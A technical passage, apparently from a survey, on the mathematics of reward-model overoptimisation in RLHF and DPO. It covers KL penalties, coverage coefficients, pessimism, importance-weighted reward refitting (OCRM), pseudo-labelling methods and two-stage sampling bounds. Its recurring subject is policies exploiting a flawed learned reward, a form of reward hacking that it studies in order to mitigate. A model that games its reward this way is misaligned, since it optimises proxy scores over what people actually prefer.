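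*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a 2024 paper, extended the curves to methods such as DPO that train no separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward. The PPO formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about equally well. The results therefore support the rise and fall more strongly than they support the formula's logarithm. Correcting the objective for response length did not remove overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

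Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues supply one. In their model, each response has an independent Gaussian reward with standard deviation s, and each prompt makes any given response relevant with probability p. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no policy can gain more than

s·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Once K reaches log(1 + 2pM), moving further from the reference policy cannot raise this ceiling. Multiplying the number of comparisons by 100 justifies only about 4.6 more units of KL divergence. Developers should therefore set the KL budget according to their data. The earlier curves don't show this dependence because they treat the reward model as given.

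The experiments support slow growth more firmly than the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, plain log M explained 99.0%, and M itself explained 57%. With noisy labels, plain log M fitted that proxy slightly better. With clean labels, the square root fitted the two larger proxies better. The experiments also differ from the theoretical model, in which comparisons give no information about unlabelled responses. They tested the proxies on new prompts with new responses, so any gains there came from generalisation, which the theorem leaves out.

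### The KL penalty and the coverage that DPO needs

The usual defence is the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the labelled responses. In the length example, the policy ends up better than the reference with β = 0.5 but much worse with β = 0.1. However, the penalty depends only on probabilities, so it is the same for moving towards a rare response whether that response has five labels or 5,000. It also does not fall as the dataset grows unless developers lower β, and it still allows very large density ratios.

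Song and colleagues show that the penalty nevertheless gives RLHF an advantage over offline DPO. They assume that both methods have learned the reward to within a mean squared error of ε on the reference policy's responses. DPO then loses at most on the order of C_glo·√ε in the true objective, where C_glo is the global coverage coefficient. For RLHF with a KL penalty, the bound replaces C_glo with the KL-ball coefficient C_ball, which is never larger and can be much smaller.

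If global coverage fails, DPO has no guarantee. The proof uses three responses, and the reference policy generates only the first two. Suppose DPO's implicit reward is too low by √ε on both. Each then has exp(−√ε/β) times its probability under the target policy, and the remaining probability goes to the third response, which has no labels. With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the third response gets 63% of the probability. Because the reference policy never generates it, the KL divergence is infinite and the true objective is minus infinity, even though the error on the data is small.

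RLHF avoids this outcome for two reasons. Its optimiser computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, so it penalises a move to the third response, while DPO controls the policy's probabilities only on the labelled responses. Developers also usually clip or normalise the learned reward, which bounds the policy's KL divergence. Without such a limit, a reward model could score the third response arbitrarily high and RLHF would fail in the same way, as Song and colleagues acknowledge.

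The result shows that a policy can have a small DPO error and still be disastrous, but not that training will find such a policy. Language models give every possible response a positive probability, so C_glo is finite in practice, though far too large to be useful. C_ball can be just as high when the constraint allows a large KL divergence. The separation matters most when the reference policy covers nearby policies reasonably well and distant ones badly.

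Song and colleagues' variant of DPO, which adds a KL penalty on fresh samples, also produced better summaries than plain DPO. The win rate, judged by GPT-4, rose from 42.2% to 46.4% for the smaller model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for the larger. Both methods used the same labels, so the improvement came from controlling the policy rather than from better data. PPO still did better, which Song and colleagues take as a sign that their theory may not explain all of its advantage. They suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better.

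### Pessimism

A KL penalty discourages responses simply because they are unfamiliar. *Pessimism* instead lowers each response's estimated reward according to how uncertain that estimate is, and optimises the lowered estimate. In the original three-response example, where A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, suppose developers score B and C by their estimated lead over A minus two standard errors. If the estimates equal the true values, 500 reference pairs give B a score of 0.5 and C a score of 0.1, so the developers would prefer B. With 5,000 pairs, the scores are 0.8 and 1.4, so they would prefer C.

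In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) assume a reward that is linear in d known features. They prove that ordinary Bradley–Terry training on n comparisons learns the parameters with an error of order √(d/n), measured on the kinds of pairs in the data. For some problems, however, the policy that picks the highest-scoring response still loses at least 0.1 in expected reward at every dataset size, because a poor response with one label or none can get the highest score by accident, however many labels the other responses have. Under the same coverage assumption, a pessimistic version of the policy loses only on the order of √(d/n).

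Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea beyond linear rewards. Their algorithm first finds the reward function that best explains the comparisons. It then keeps every function in the class whose log-likelihood is within a set margin of the best, and chooses

π̂ = argmax_π min_r ( E_π[r] − E_μ[r] ),

where r ranges over the functions it has kept and μ is a fixed reference distribution. Subtracting E_μ[r] is necessary because comparisons determine only differences in reward. A policy does well under this rule only if every plausible reward function rates it highly, which is unlikely for a policy that relies on responses the data barely cover.

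The guarantee requires the data to cover only the policy that π̂ has to compete with. RLHF with a KL penalty needs a stronger condition, that the data cover a whole ball of policies, and Song and colleagues conjecture that the KL penalty alone cannot achieve the guarantee under the weaker one. However, the data must cover complete sequences, because labellers judge whole responses rather than individual tokens. Zhan and colleagues prove lower bounds showing that this makes learning harder than in ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the learner observes a reward at every step. The requirement is demanding for language models because their responses are long.

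Choosing the policy is also computationally hard in general. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the strict confidence set with a penalty term, while Song and colleagues regard the original method as intractable and hard to scale to language models. Practical versions need a cheaper measure of uncertainty, and an ordinary reward model outputs only a single score. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, propose a model that outputs a distribution over rewards, from which they derive the pessimistic score

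r̃(x,a) = −β·log E[exp(−r/β)].

For a Gaussian distribution with mean m and variance v, this is m − v/(2β), so a weaker KL penalty (smaller β) means subtracting more for the same variance. Hahami and colleagues show that common ways of combining several reward models, such as taking their mean or lowest score, are limits or approximations of this formula. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead penalises the policy using the reward model's compressed internal features. If the reward is linear in those features, this penalty is equivalent to pessimism.

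A KL penalty can also hurt a policy when the reward model is pessimistic. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty, but those trained on a pessimistic one did better without it, because the penalty excluded good policies far from the reference.

None of this fixes a misspecified reward model. In the length example, more reference pairs shrink the confidence set around θ = 0.5 until almost no uncertainty remains. The pessimistic policy then matches the ordinary one and still favours C.

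### Whether a preference model depends less on who wrote the data

A *preference model* takes two responses together and predicts which one people will prefer, without scoring either separately. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that such a model depends much less than a reward model on the policy that generated its training data. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, its best prediction for a pair is the share of people who prefer one response to the other, which doesn't depend on the policy that produced the responses.

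A reward model's scores are independent of the sampling policy only if the Bradley–Terry assumption holds. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting rewards reproduce each response's average win rate against the policy that generated the data. If no set of scores can match all the pairwise preferences, changing the sampling policy changes those averages and therefore the rewards.

In one example, three people each have a consistent ranking of three responses, but two prefer the first to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. If the policy samples the three responses equally often, the fitted rewards are equal. If it samples the second response 80% of the time and the others 10% each, the fitted rewards are about 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The reward model then predicts that 72% of people prefer the first response to the third, when only a third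 do. A preference model could represent the cycle exactly under either policy.

So the claim is correct for misspecification that comes from the Bradley–Terry assumption. It does not extend to a network that is too small or too simple, because a preference model that cannot express people's choices will also fit best where its data are concentrated. It also does not hold for limited data, as Munos and colleagues note, and a preference model may need more data than a reward model. In the original three-response example, the pair of B and C makes up 0.18% of reference pairs and 16% of target pairs, a ratio of about 90, compared with 26 for C alone. A reward model can infer how B compares with C from the far more numerous comparisons of each with A, but a preference model has to learn the relation directly unless its network generalises in a similar way.

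The published experiments do not settle the matter. On a summarisation task with a large language model as judge, the best policy trained with a preference model beat the RLHF baseline in about 60% of comparisons. Munos and colleagues caution that the two approaches are hard to compare fairly because they rely on different learned models, and that they did not aim to show that either is superior. The comparison also does not vary who wrote the training responses, as a direct test of their claim would require.

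## Adapting the reward model without new preference labels

Labelling the new policy's responses would let a misspecified reward model fit them better, but takes time and money each round. Ackermann and colleagues propose Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM), which instead reuses the old comparisons and gives more weight to those that the new policy would be likely to produce. Other methods make up for the missing labels with assumptions, for example that the answer a policy gives most often is a good one.

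### Importance weighting

Suppose developers have labelled pairs from the reference policy π0 but want the average loss on pairs from a later policy π. They can multiply each pair's loss by

w = [π(a⁺|x)/π0(a⁺|x)] · [π(a⁻|x)/π0(a⁻|x)].

The frequency of the prompt and the chance that people prefer a⁺ to a⁻ are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the weight and leave only the two density ratios. The weighted average over reference pairs then equals the unweighted average over pairs from π.

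In the length example, the best multiplier θ was 0.5 on reference pairs and about −0.3 on pairs from the β = 0.25 policy. The correction works with unlimited data, where weighted reference pairs also give about −0.3.

Weighting pairs is fragile with limited data. The density ratios of A, B and C under that policy are again 0.47, 3.5 and 26, so a comparison of A with B has a weight of 1.7 and a comparison of B with C has a weight of about 90. Only about two in 1,000 reference pairs compare B with C, but they carry a quarter of the weight of all pairs with different responses, so one unusual verdict can change θ a great deal. Weighting pairs also reduces the effective sample size more than weighting single responses does, because the average squared weight is itself squared, from 8 to 64. By the usual formula, 1,000 reference pairs are equivalent to about 16 pairs from the new policy.

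Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound with the same dependence on large weights. Let θ̃ minimise the weighted loss on n comparisons, and let θ* be the best parameters for π. If no pair's loss exceeds c and no weight exceeds W, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

L_π(θ̃) − L_π(θ*) ≤ 4W·R_n + W·c·√(2·ln(2/δ)/n).

R_n is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the reward model could fit random labels on n pairs. For models with bounded parameters, it shrinks towards zero, typically as 1/√n, so the whole bound does too. But W multiplies both terms, so n must grow as W² to keep the same guarantee. In the example, leaving aside pairs of identical responses, W is about 90, and the bound requires about 8,000 times as many comparisons as it would with W = 1. That is a worst case, and the factor of 64 is a better guide here. Weights can be much larger for long responses. If each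 token in a pair of 50-token summaries is 10% more likely under the new policy, the pair's weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000.

Statisticians have two standard ways to make such weights less extreme. *Flattening* raises each weight to a power η between 0 and 1, where η = 0 gives ordinary training and η = 1 gives the full correction. *Relative* weights replace the denominator with a mixture of the old and new distributions, with a share α for the old one, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). Both methods reduce variance by giving up part of the correction.

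### The OCRM procedure and its results

Ackermann and colleagues refit the reward model in stages. Refitting it after every policy update would be ideal, but they consider that too computationally demanding. At the start of each stage, they compute the weights under the current policy and use them to refit the reward model on the original comparisons. They then reset the optimiser and PPO's value function, which estimates expected reward, and run PPO against the refitted model. They also change the KL penalty to measure distance from the policy at the start of the stage, because the refitted reward model should be accurate there. The first stage is ordinary RLHF, since all the weights are 1.

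The first test used the full weights on a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward model with four hidden units. Standard PPO stopped improving, while the staged method came close to the optimal policy in three stages.

In the language-model experiments, a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labelled about 278,000 pairs. The main task was summarising Reddit posts, and the win rate is how often the gold model preferred the policy's summary to the dataset's reference summary. Over three seeds, the mean win rate (± standard deviation) for Pythia 1B, a small open model, was 62.9 ± 2.7% with PPO, 71.4 ± 2.9% with two-stage OCRM and 73.6 ± 1.7% with three-stage OCRM. PPO and three-stage OCRM both trained on 300,000 samples. OCRM also outperformed PPO in single runs on other models. With three stages, the summarisation win rate rose from 80.5% to 89.6% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and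 from 47.3% to 75.4% for Pythia 2.8B. Gains on a chatbot task were smaller, about three points for each of two models. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

### How much the weights contribute

OCRM changes several things at once. Ackermann and colleagues separated some of them in a single-seed ablation with Pythia 1B.

| Method | Win rate | Gold score |
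|---|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% | −8.62 |
| PPO with value function and optimiser reset | 60.0% | −8.41 |
| PPO with only the KL reference moved | 67.5% | −7.71 |
| OCRM, two stages | 68.6% | −7.56 |
| OCRM, three stages | 71.7% | −7.28 |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model accounted for 7.9 points of the 12.1-point gap between PPO and the three-stage method. The two-stage method scored only 1.1 points higher than moving the reference alone, a difference smaller than the spread between seeds in the main experiment.

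The exact solution of the KL objective suggests that the reference matters so much because moving it weakens the penalty. If the reward model never changed and each stage reached its optimum, m stages would multiply π0 by exp(m·r̂/β), the same as one stage with a penalty of β/m. Ackermann and colleagues tested a smaller β alone, which improved PPO's gold score but not to OCRM's level. PPO did better with β = 0.03 than with their default of 0.05, but they kept the default in the main comparison because they had not tuned β for OCRM either, so that comparison does not show PPO at its best.

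The weights were almost constant. All the language-model runs in the main comparison used η = 0.001 and α = 0.9. The mixture caps the ratio at 10, and 10 to the power 0.001 is 1.002, so no pair's weight could be more than about 0.2% above normal. A pair that had become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely under the new policy would still have a weight of 0.9. In the length example, such weights would change θ by less than 0.001, whereas the full correction changes it by 0.8. Ackermann and colleagues justify the exponent as roughly taking a geometric mean of the token ratios for responses of 106 tokens. An exact geometric mean over both responses would need an exponent of about 0.005, so their weights vary even less than that mean would.

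Stronger weighting did not clearly help. With a slightly different version of Pythia 1B, two stages and no mixture, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, compared with 64.4% for PPO. The lack of a clear trend across a thirtyfold increase suggests that the weights were not responsible for much of the gain.

Refitting the reward model could, even without the weights, explain why three-stage OCRM still beats the moved reference by 4.2 points. A reward model refitted on the same data will make somewhat different accidental errors, so a policy that has learned to exploit the first model loses part of that advantage under the second. Refitting with every weight equal to 1 would test this directly, but the ablation lacks that run. The language-model results are therefore good evidence for training in stages with a moving reference, but weak evidence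 for importance weighting. The toy experiment, which uses unflattened weights, is better evidence that the correction can work, but only where density ratios stay manageable.

### Weights without the density ratio

Developers cannot compute π0 for many public datasets because they don't have the models that generated the responses. In *WPO*, Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) drop the denominator and weight each pair in the DPO loss by π(a⁺|x)·π(a⁻|x), its probability under the current policy. They reason that if one sampled pairs from the current policy and kept only those in the dataset, each pair would appear in proportion to this product. In practice, they use the geometric mean of the token probabilities and rescale it so that the policy's own samples have weights near 1.

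Ackermann and colleagues point out that this adjustment is correct only if the data came from a uniform distribution. Otherwise, the weighted data still reflect how often the old policy sampled each response. In the length example, comparisons of B with C make up 1% of the reference pairs with different responses and should make up 25% under the new policy. Multiplying by the raw product lowers their share to 0.6%.

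WPO can still help by discounting responses that the policy would never write. On UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI-judged comparisons, it raised a Mistral model's length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 20.6% to 24.4% and a Llama model's from 28.2% to 33.8%. (This win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.) Weighting by the dispreferred response alone kept most of the benefit. However, WPO beat DPO in three of Ackermann and colleagues' six comparisons and lost in the other three. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not close the gap to on-policy data.

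### Pseudo-labels on the policy's own samples

Another approach is to sample from the new policy and use a model to choose the better responses. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) assume that the answer a policy gives most often is probably right. They sample ten responses to each prompt and group them by meaning. If the largest group contains at least half of the responses, they pair its highest-scoring member, as the preferred response, with a random response from outside the group. They add these pairs to the human comparisons, refit the reward model and train the policy again from the start.

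These pseudo-labels agreed with a simulated annotator 59% of the time, compared with 56% for labels from the existing reward model and 50% for guessing. Human raters preferred the resulting policy's answers to a fixed competitor's 57.4% of the time, compared with 55.1% for PPO. The half-of-responses threshold tends to discard open-ended prompts, such as a request for a five-word sentence about one's day, because they have no single answer to agree on. Developers most need a learned reward for these prompts. When Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented the method for their summarisation task, it averaged 57.1%, below PPO, with a standard deviation of nearly ten points.

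A more recent method, SAVE, relies on the reward model's own scores. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a second output, the *value head*, that predicts the average score of the current policy's responses to a prompt. Responses that score above this prediction count as good and those below it as bad. The method leaves out responses that score close to the prediction, with a threshold that loosens during training, and skips prompts whose remaining responses are all good or all bad. It then trains the reward model to score good responses further above the prediction and bad ones further below it, and refits the value head.

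SAVE raised the average accuracy of a public 3-billion-parameter reward model on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 76.7% with one policy and to 77.3% with a stronger one. Training the same model further on old comparisons raised accuracy to 76.4%. With a frozen policy, accuracy reached 76.4% and 76.5% respectively, so fresh samples from a changing policy added 0.3 and 0.8 points. The benchmarks use fixed sets of responses, so they only indirectly test accuracy on the policy's new responses.

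The effect on the policies was less uniform. With the stronger policy, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 51.7% with a fixed reward model and 53.3% with SAVE. It reached 54.2% when Wang and colleagues trained a fresh policy against the improved reward model. With the weaker policy, joint training raised the length-controlled rate from 16.3% to 17.9% but lowered the raw win rate from 24.4% to 21.6%.

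The method is also sensitive to design details. Accuracy fell to about 69% when Wang and colleagues replaced the value head's prediction with the average score of the sampled responses, which is what the value head learns to predict. They also prove that, under certain local conditions, ordinary policy training raises the reward model's self-supervised loss, so the policy keeps producing informative samples. But that loss measures disagreement with labels the reward model generated, and people may disagree with those labels.

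### Using the policy's hidden states

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose R2M, which also gives the reward model the policy's final-layer hidden states, the activations from which the policy predicts each token. They assume that these activations contain information about response quality that the reward model's own features miss. In support, they found that responses with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than responses with different labels, especially in the deeper layers.

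A small attention module combines the hidden states with the reward model's representation of the response, and the influence of the hidden states grows during training. After each policy update, the method treats the highest-scoring response to each prompt as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as dispreferred, and uses these pairs to update only the attention module and the scoring layer. Scores within each group of responses would otherwise become nearly identical late in training, so an extra loss term spreads them out.

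The published comparisons include versions that use only the hidden states or only the self-labelled updates. All the runs below used RLOO, an alternative to PPO that compares each response's score with the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. The chat results are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on AlpacaEval 2, and the summaries come from Pythia 2.8B.

| Reward model | Chat, length-controlled win rate | Summaries, win rate |
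|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Scoring layer updated on its own labels | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| Hidden states added, no updates | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| Hidden states and updates (R2M) | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Neither part is reliable alone. Self-labelling helped in chat but lowered performance by more than eight points in summarisation, and untrained hidden states lowered it in both. Replacing the hidden states with random noise of the same mean and variance gave 25.4% in chat, so the benefit does not come just from having more parameters to train. The reward model's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6% with the Llama policy.

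Wang and colleagues later tested R2M with other reward models and judges and found smaller gains. R2M raised the length-controlled win rate of Qwen 2.5 3B by 1.1 points, compared with the 3.1 points Huang and colleagues had reported with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm. It raised the win rate of a newer 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by 0.3 points.

### Domain-invariant features

Density ratios become useless when the old and new responses hardly overlap. The *Wasserstein distance*, the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another, stays finite even then. DIAL, the method in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025), uses a critic network to estimate this distance between the reward model's internal representations of labelled and unlabelled responses. It trains the reward model to reduce the distance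 while still predicting the labelled preferences, which should give the model features that mean the same thing in both sets.

Their bound on the target error ε_T is

ε_T ≤ ε_S + (K/2)·W₁,

where ε_S is the error on the labelled data, W₁ is the Wasserstein distance and K limits how fast the learned reward can change between nearby responses. The errors are average predicted probabilities of the wrong choice. The result needs a further assumption, that nearby responses also have similar true quality. Otherwise a new pair could lie right beside a labelled pair and have the opposite preference. The reward model would then get the new pair wrong even though W₁ was almost zero.

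Wu and Choudhury describe this failure in a toy task where the model must find the odd item in a list. If the labelled lists contain fruits and one vegetable, and the unlabelled lists contain vegetables and one fruit, the model can match fruit in one set with vegetables in the other and learn the wrong rule. They suggest more varied unlabelled data as a remedy. In their tests on ordinary food categories, the method usually found the right rule, and accuracy rose from 32% to 56%, compared with 20% for guessing.

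Most of their experiments test changes of domain rather than policy. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1% for transfer from English preferences to Korean, Thai and Chinese, and from 67.1% to 70.3% for transfer from formal to noisy text. With ten labelled examples, average accuracy rose from 84.5% to 92.0%. The rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.508 to 0.556 for transfer from short argument fragments to full essays, but a simpler baseline reached 0.562.

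In one experiment that does address policy shift, Wu and Choudhury trained a policy on 227 prompts to comply with harmless questions that sound dangerous and refuse harmful ones. After each pass of PPO, they sampled one response per prompt and adapted the reward model to those samples without labelling them. Over three seeds, the true reward rose faster than with a fixed reward model and was also higher on held-out prompts. The choice between complying and refusing is much simpler than most preferences, so it probably carries over to new responses more easily than a judgement of style or accuracy.

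### Responses that nobody has labelled

Importance weighting can only reweight labels that have already been collected. In the length example, about one in six datasets of 1,000 reference pairs contains no comparison of B with C, and no weighting scheme can recover people's preference between them from such a dataset. If the reward model is realisable, full importance weights correct no bias in the long run and usually make the estimate noisier.

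Pseudo-labels cover the new responses, but the models that produce them may share the original mistake. Suppose developers in the length example sample as many pairs from the β = 0.25 policy as they have from the reference policy, and let the reward model label them. With θ = 0.5, the reward model always gives the longer response a higher reward, so it labels C, the worst of the three responses, as the winner whenever a new pair compares C with another response. Fitting the reward model to the human labels and its own labels together raises θ from 0.5 to about 2.1. This makes the reward model more confident in the same error, and the policy will produce C more often.

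Filtering out uncertain responses doesn't prevent this, because C has the highest score and a confidence threshold would remove it last. Relying on agreement among samples also fails once the policy writes C most of the time. Hidden states or shared features could help if they distinguish useful length from padding, but the reward model still needs some human labels to learn which one people prefer.

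## Sampling from an intermediate, KL-regularised policy

New human labels can correct errors that reweighting and pseudo-labels leave in place. Ideally, people would label the target policy's responses, but that policy doesn't exist yet. Developers can instead use an *intermediate policy*, a rough version of the target. They train a reward model on a first batch of labels, train the intermediate policy against it with the usual KL penalty, and then ask people to compare the policy's responses. Zhao and colleagues prove that this one extra batch is enough to learn a near-optimal policy, provided the first batch is large enough.

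### Two-stage mixed-policy sampling

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Sample two responses from the reference policy π0 to each of m prompts, and ask people to compare them.
2. Fit a first reward model r̂1 to these comparisons.
3. Form the intermediate policy π1, with π1(a|x) proportional to π0(a|x)·exp(r̂1(x,a)/β).
4. Sample two responses from π1 to each of n prompts, and ask people to compare them.
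5. Fit a final reward model r̂ to all m + n comparisons, and output the policy π̂, with π̂(a|x) proportional to π0(a|x)·exp(r̂(x,a)/β).

The first three steps are ordinary RLHF, so developers who have finished one round already have an intermediate policy. The last step tilts π0 again, not π1, so the KL penalty still measures distance from the original reference. A version for direct ratings samples one response per prompt and fits the ratings by least squares.

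People label responses in only two batches, and the policy stays fixed during each. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with earlier hybrid algorithms, which also start from an existing dataset but can need as many further rounds as there are possible responses.

### Why the loss depends on squared error

Let J(π) be the true objective, E[r] − β·KL(π‖π0), and let the loss of a policy be the amount by which it falls short of the target policy π*. The rearrangement that proved the exact solution optimal also gives the loss:

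J(π*) − J(π) = β·KL(π‖π*).

*Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same identity for multi-step problems. It attributes fast learning to the objective's strong concavity. The objective curves downwards around its maximum, so a small departure from the best policy lowers it by an amount proportional to the square of the departure.

Zhao and colleagues turn this into a bound on the effect of reward errors. Let e = r̂ − r. For some function f between r and r̂, with π_f the policy that f produces by tilting π0,

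J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (1/β)·E_π_f[e²].

The proof treats the loss as a function of the errors. The loss and its slope are both zero when the errors are zero, which leaves only a second-order term. That term is a variance within each prompt, so an error that is the same for all of a prompt's responses adds nothing to the loss.

Earlier proofs bounded the reward errors under π* and π̂ separately, by their average absolute size. The two errors' contributions to the loss largely cancel when π̂ is close to π*, which separate bounds do not account for. Absolute error falls as one over the square root of the number of comparisons, so those proofs require on the order of 1/ε² comparisons for a loss of ε. A bound based on squared error requires only on the order of 1/ε, because squared error falls as one over the number of comparisons.

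In the original three-response example, where A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 0.5, suppose a reward model scores them at 0, 0.8 and 1.2. The resulting policy has a loss of 0.064. If the errors were a tenth as large, the loss would be about 0.001, roughly a sixtieth of that.

This fast rate applies to the regularised objective, not to reward alone. With the smaller errors, the policy's expected reward is 0.049 below the target policy's, nearly fifty times the loss in the regularised objective. Because the policy stays closer to the reference, its lower KL penalty offsets almost all of the difference in reward. Developers who care about the reward itself and regard the penalty only as a safeguard therefore gain less from the theorem than the 1/ε rate suggests.

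### What the first stage has to achieve

The bound involves the error under π_f, a policy nobody has sampled from, so the first stage has to make π1 a good substitute for π_f.

Suppose r̂1 and r̂ are both within β of the true reward r on every response, after subtracting a constant for each prompt. Since f lies between r and r̂, it is within β of r and so within 2β of r̂1. Tilting by f instead of r̂1 changes each response's weight by a factor between e⁻² and e², and the normalising sum can add another factor of e². No response is therefore more than e⁴ (about 55) times as likely under π_f as under π1, whatever the prompt and however badly π0 covered the target policy.

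By the definition of D², an error of at most β everywhere follows from a mean squared error of at most β²/D² on the reference data. With m comparisons, the mean squared error is of order e^B·log N/m, where B is the largest possible reward and N is the number of reward functions needed to approximate every function the model can express. So m has to be of order

(D²/β²)·e^B·log N.

The final fit includes the first batch because r̂ must also stay within β everywhere. Comparisons from π1 alone would not guarantee this for responses that π1 rarely generates.

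A first stage that is less accurate than this can do harm. Suppose β = 0.1 and an unlucky first batch gives estimates of 0 for A, 1.2 for B and 0.8 for C, wrongly ranking C below B. The intermediate policy then produces C only 0.2% of the time, compared with 1% for the reference policy and over 99.9% for the target policy. The second batch would contain less information about the best response than another batch from the reference. With β = 0.5, the same estimates would still raise C's share from 1% to 2.5%, because the tilt magnifies errors less.

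### Why coverage adds to the cost instead of multiplying it

Once π1 covers π_f to within e⁴, the loss is at most (e⁴/β)·E_π1[e²]. The second batch comes from π1 itself, so this mean squared error is of order e^B·log N/n, and a loss of order ε requires n of order e^B·log N/(βε). The total number of comparisons is therefore of order

e^B·log N·(D²/β² + 1/(βε)).

Coverage appears only in the first term, which does not depend on ε. Poor coverage therefore increases only the number of samples needed to bring the reward error down to β. Further accuracy comes from samples that already cover the relevant policies.

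Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound using the KL-ball coefficient, C_ball. Here C_ball/(βε) replaces the sum in brackets, so coverage multiplies the whole bound. The proof relies on the reference policy's coverage throughout, so the bound does not reflect any benefit from the second stage. They leave open whether an additive bound can be proved under KL-ball coverage. In the three-response example, D² is 99 for preferences and C_ball is 100, which gives the following values when β = 0.5.

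| Loss ε | Sum, D²/β² + 1/(βε) | Product, C_ball/(βε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 416 | 2,000 |
| 0.01 | 596 | 20,000 |
| 0.001 | 2,396 | 200,000 |

Both columns omit e^B·log N and numerical constants, so they compare the two formulas but are not sample sizes. The comparison also assumes a single prompt. With 1,000 equally common prompts of this kind and unrestricted rewards, D² is about 100,000 while C_ball remains 100. The first stage then contributes about 400,000, and the sum is smaller than the product only for losses below about 0.0005. The theorem is useful mainly when the reward model generalises across prompts, which makes D² much smaller.

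*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) determines how many direct ratings of K possible responses are needed when all the data come from the reference policy. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, gives this number as order K·C/(ε·max{ε, β}), where C is the target policy's largest density ratio. When ε is below β, coverage multiplies 1/(βε), and no method that uses only reference ratings can avoid this in the worst case.

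### The lower bound and where the fast rate ends

Zhao and colleagues prove that for β below 1/4 and ε below 1/256, any algorithm needs at least on the order of

min{log N/(βε), log N/ε²}

comparisons on some problem. Their construction has M equally common prompts with two responses each. One response is better by a small amount c, and the learner has to find out which one for each prompt. The KL penalty makes indecision cheap: splitting the probability equally costs only about c²/β. To reach a loss of ε, the learner must therefore detect differences of order √(βε), which takes about 1/(βε) comparisons per prompt. When ε is large relative to β, indecision costs an amount proportional to c, and the requirement becomes 1/ε² per prompt.

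The lower bound matches the number of samples attributed to the second stage when ε is small. It doesn't establish how many the first stage needs, because the reference policy in this construction generates both responses equally often. Neither response is rare, so no extra samples are needed to cover one, and the D²/β² term could be larger than necessary.

*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) finds a similar change of rate when a learner rates one of K responses in each of T rounds. If β is at least √(K/T), the total loss over all rounds must grow at least as fast as (K/β)·log(Tβ²/K). For smaller β, the total loss is about √(KT) in the worst case, as it would be without a KL penalty. With 100 possible responses and 10,000 rounds, the rate changes at β = 0.1.

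### The three-response example with a second stage

Suppose developers label 1,000 reference pairs in the example with β = 0.5 and get reward estimates of 0, 0.8 and 1.2 for A, B and C. The errors on B and C are each a little over one standard error, which is ordinary for a batch of that size. C's estimate is too low by 0.8, which is more than β, but comparisons determine rewards only up to an added constant. Adding 0.4 to all three estimates makes the errors 0.4, 0.2 and −0.4, so the first-stage condition holds.

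| Policy that writes the pairs | Probabilities of A, B, C | Target policy's density ratio for C | √(1 + χ²) | Pairs per 1,000 that compare C with another response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 26 | 2.8 | 20 |
| Intermediate | 0.62, 0.31, 0.08 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 140 |
| Target | 0.43, 0.31, 0.26 | 1 | 1 | 380 |

Although the intermediate policy badly underrates C, it still produces C almost eight times as often as the reference policy does. Pairs that compare B with C increase by an even larger factor, from about 2 to 46 per 1,000.

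After the first 1,000 pairs, the standard error of C's estimated lead over A is about 0.67. Another 1,000 reference pairs would reduce it to 0.47. If the second 1,000 pairs come from the intermediate policy instead, it falls to 0.22, which would take about 9,000 pairs in total using the reference policy alone. By the second-order approximation, the expected loss of the final policy is about 0.011 with 1,000 pairs from each policy and 0.046 with 2,000 reference pairs.

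The theorem's bound is far more conservative than this. Its proof requires at least 32·D²·e^B·log N/β² comparisons in the first stage, which here is about 94,000 times log N. The bound must hold for every reward function with the same D² and B, and the proof uses loose constants, so the bound is unsuitable for choosing a batch size.

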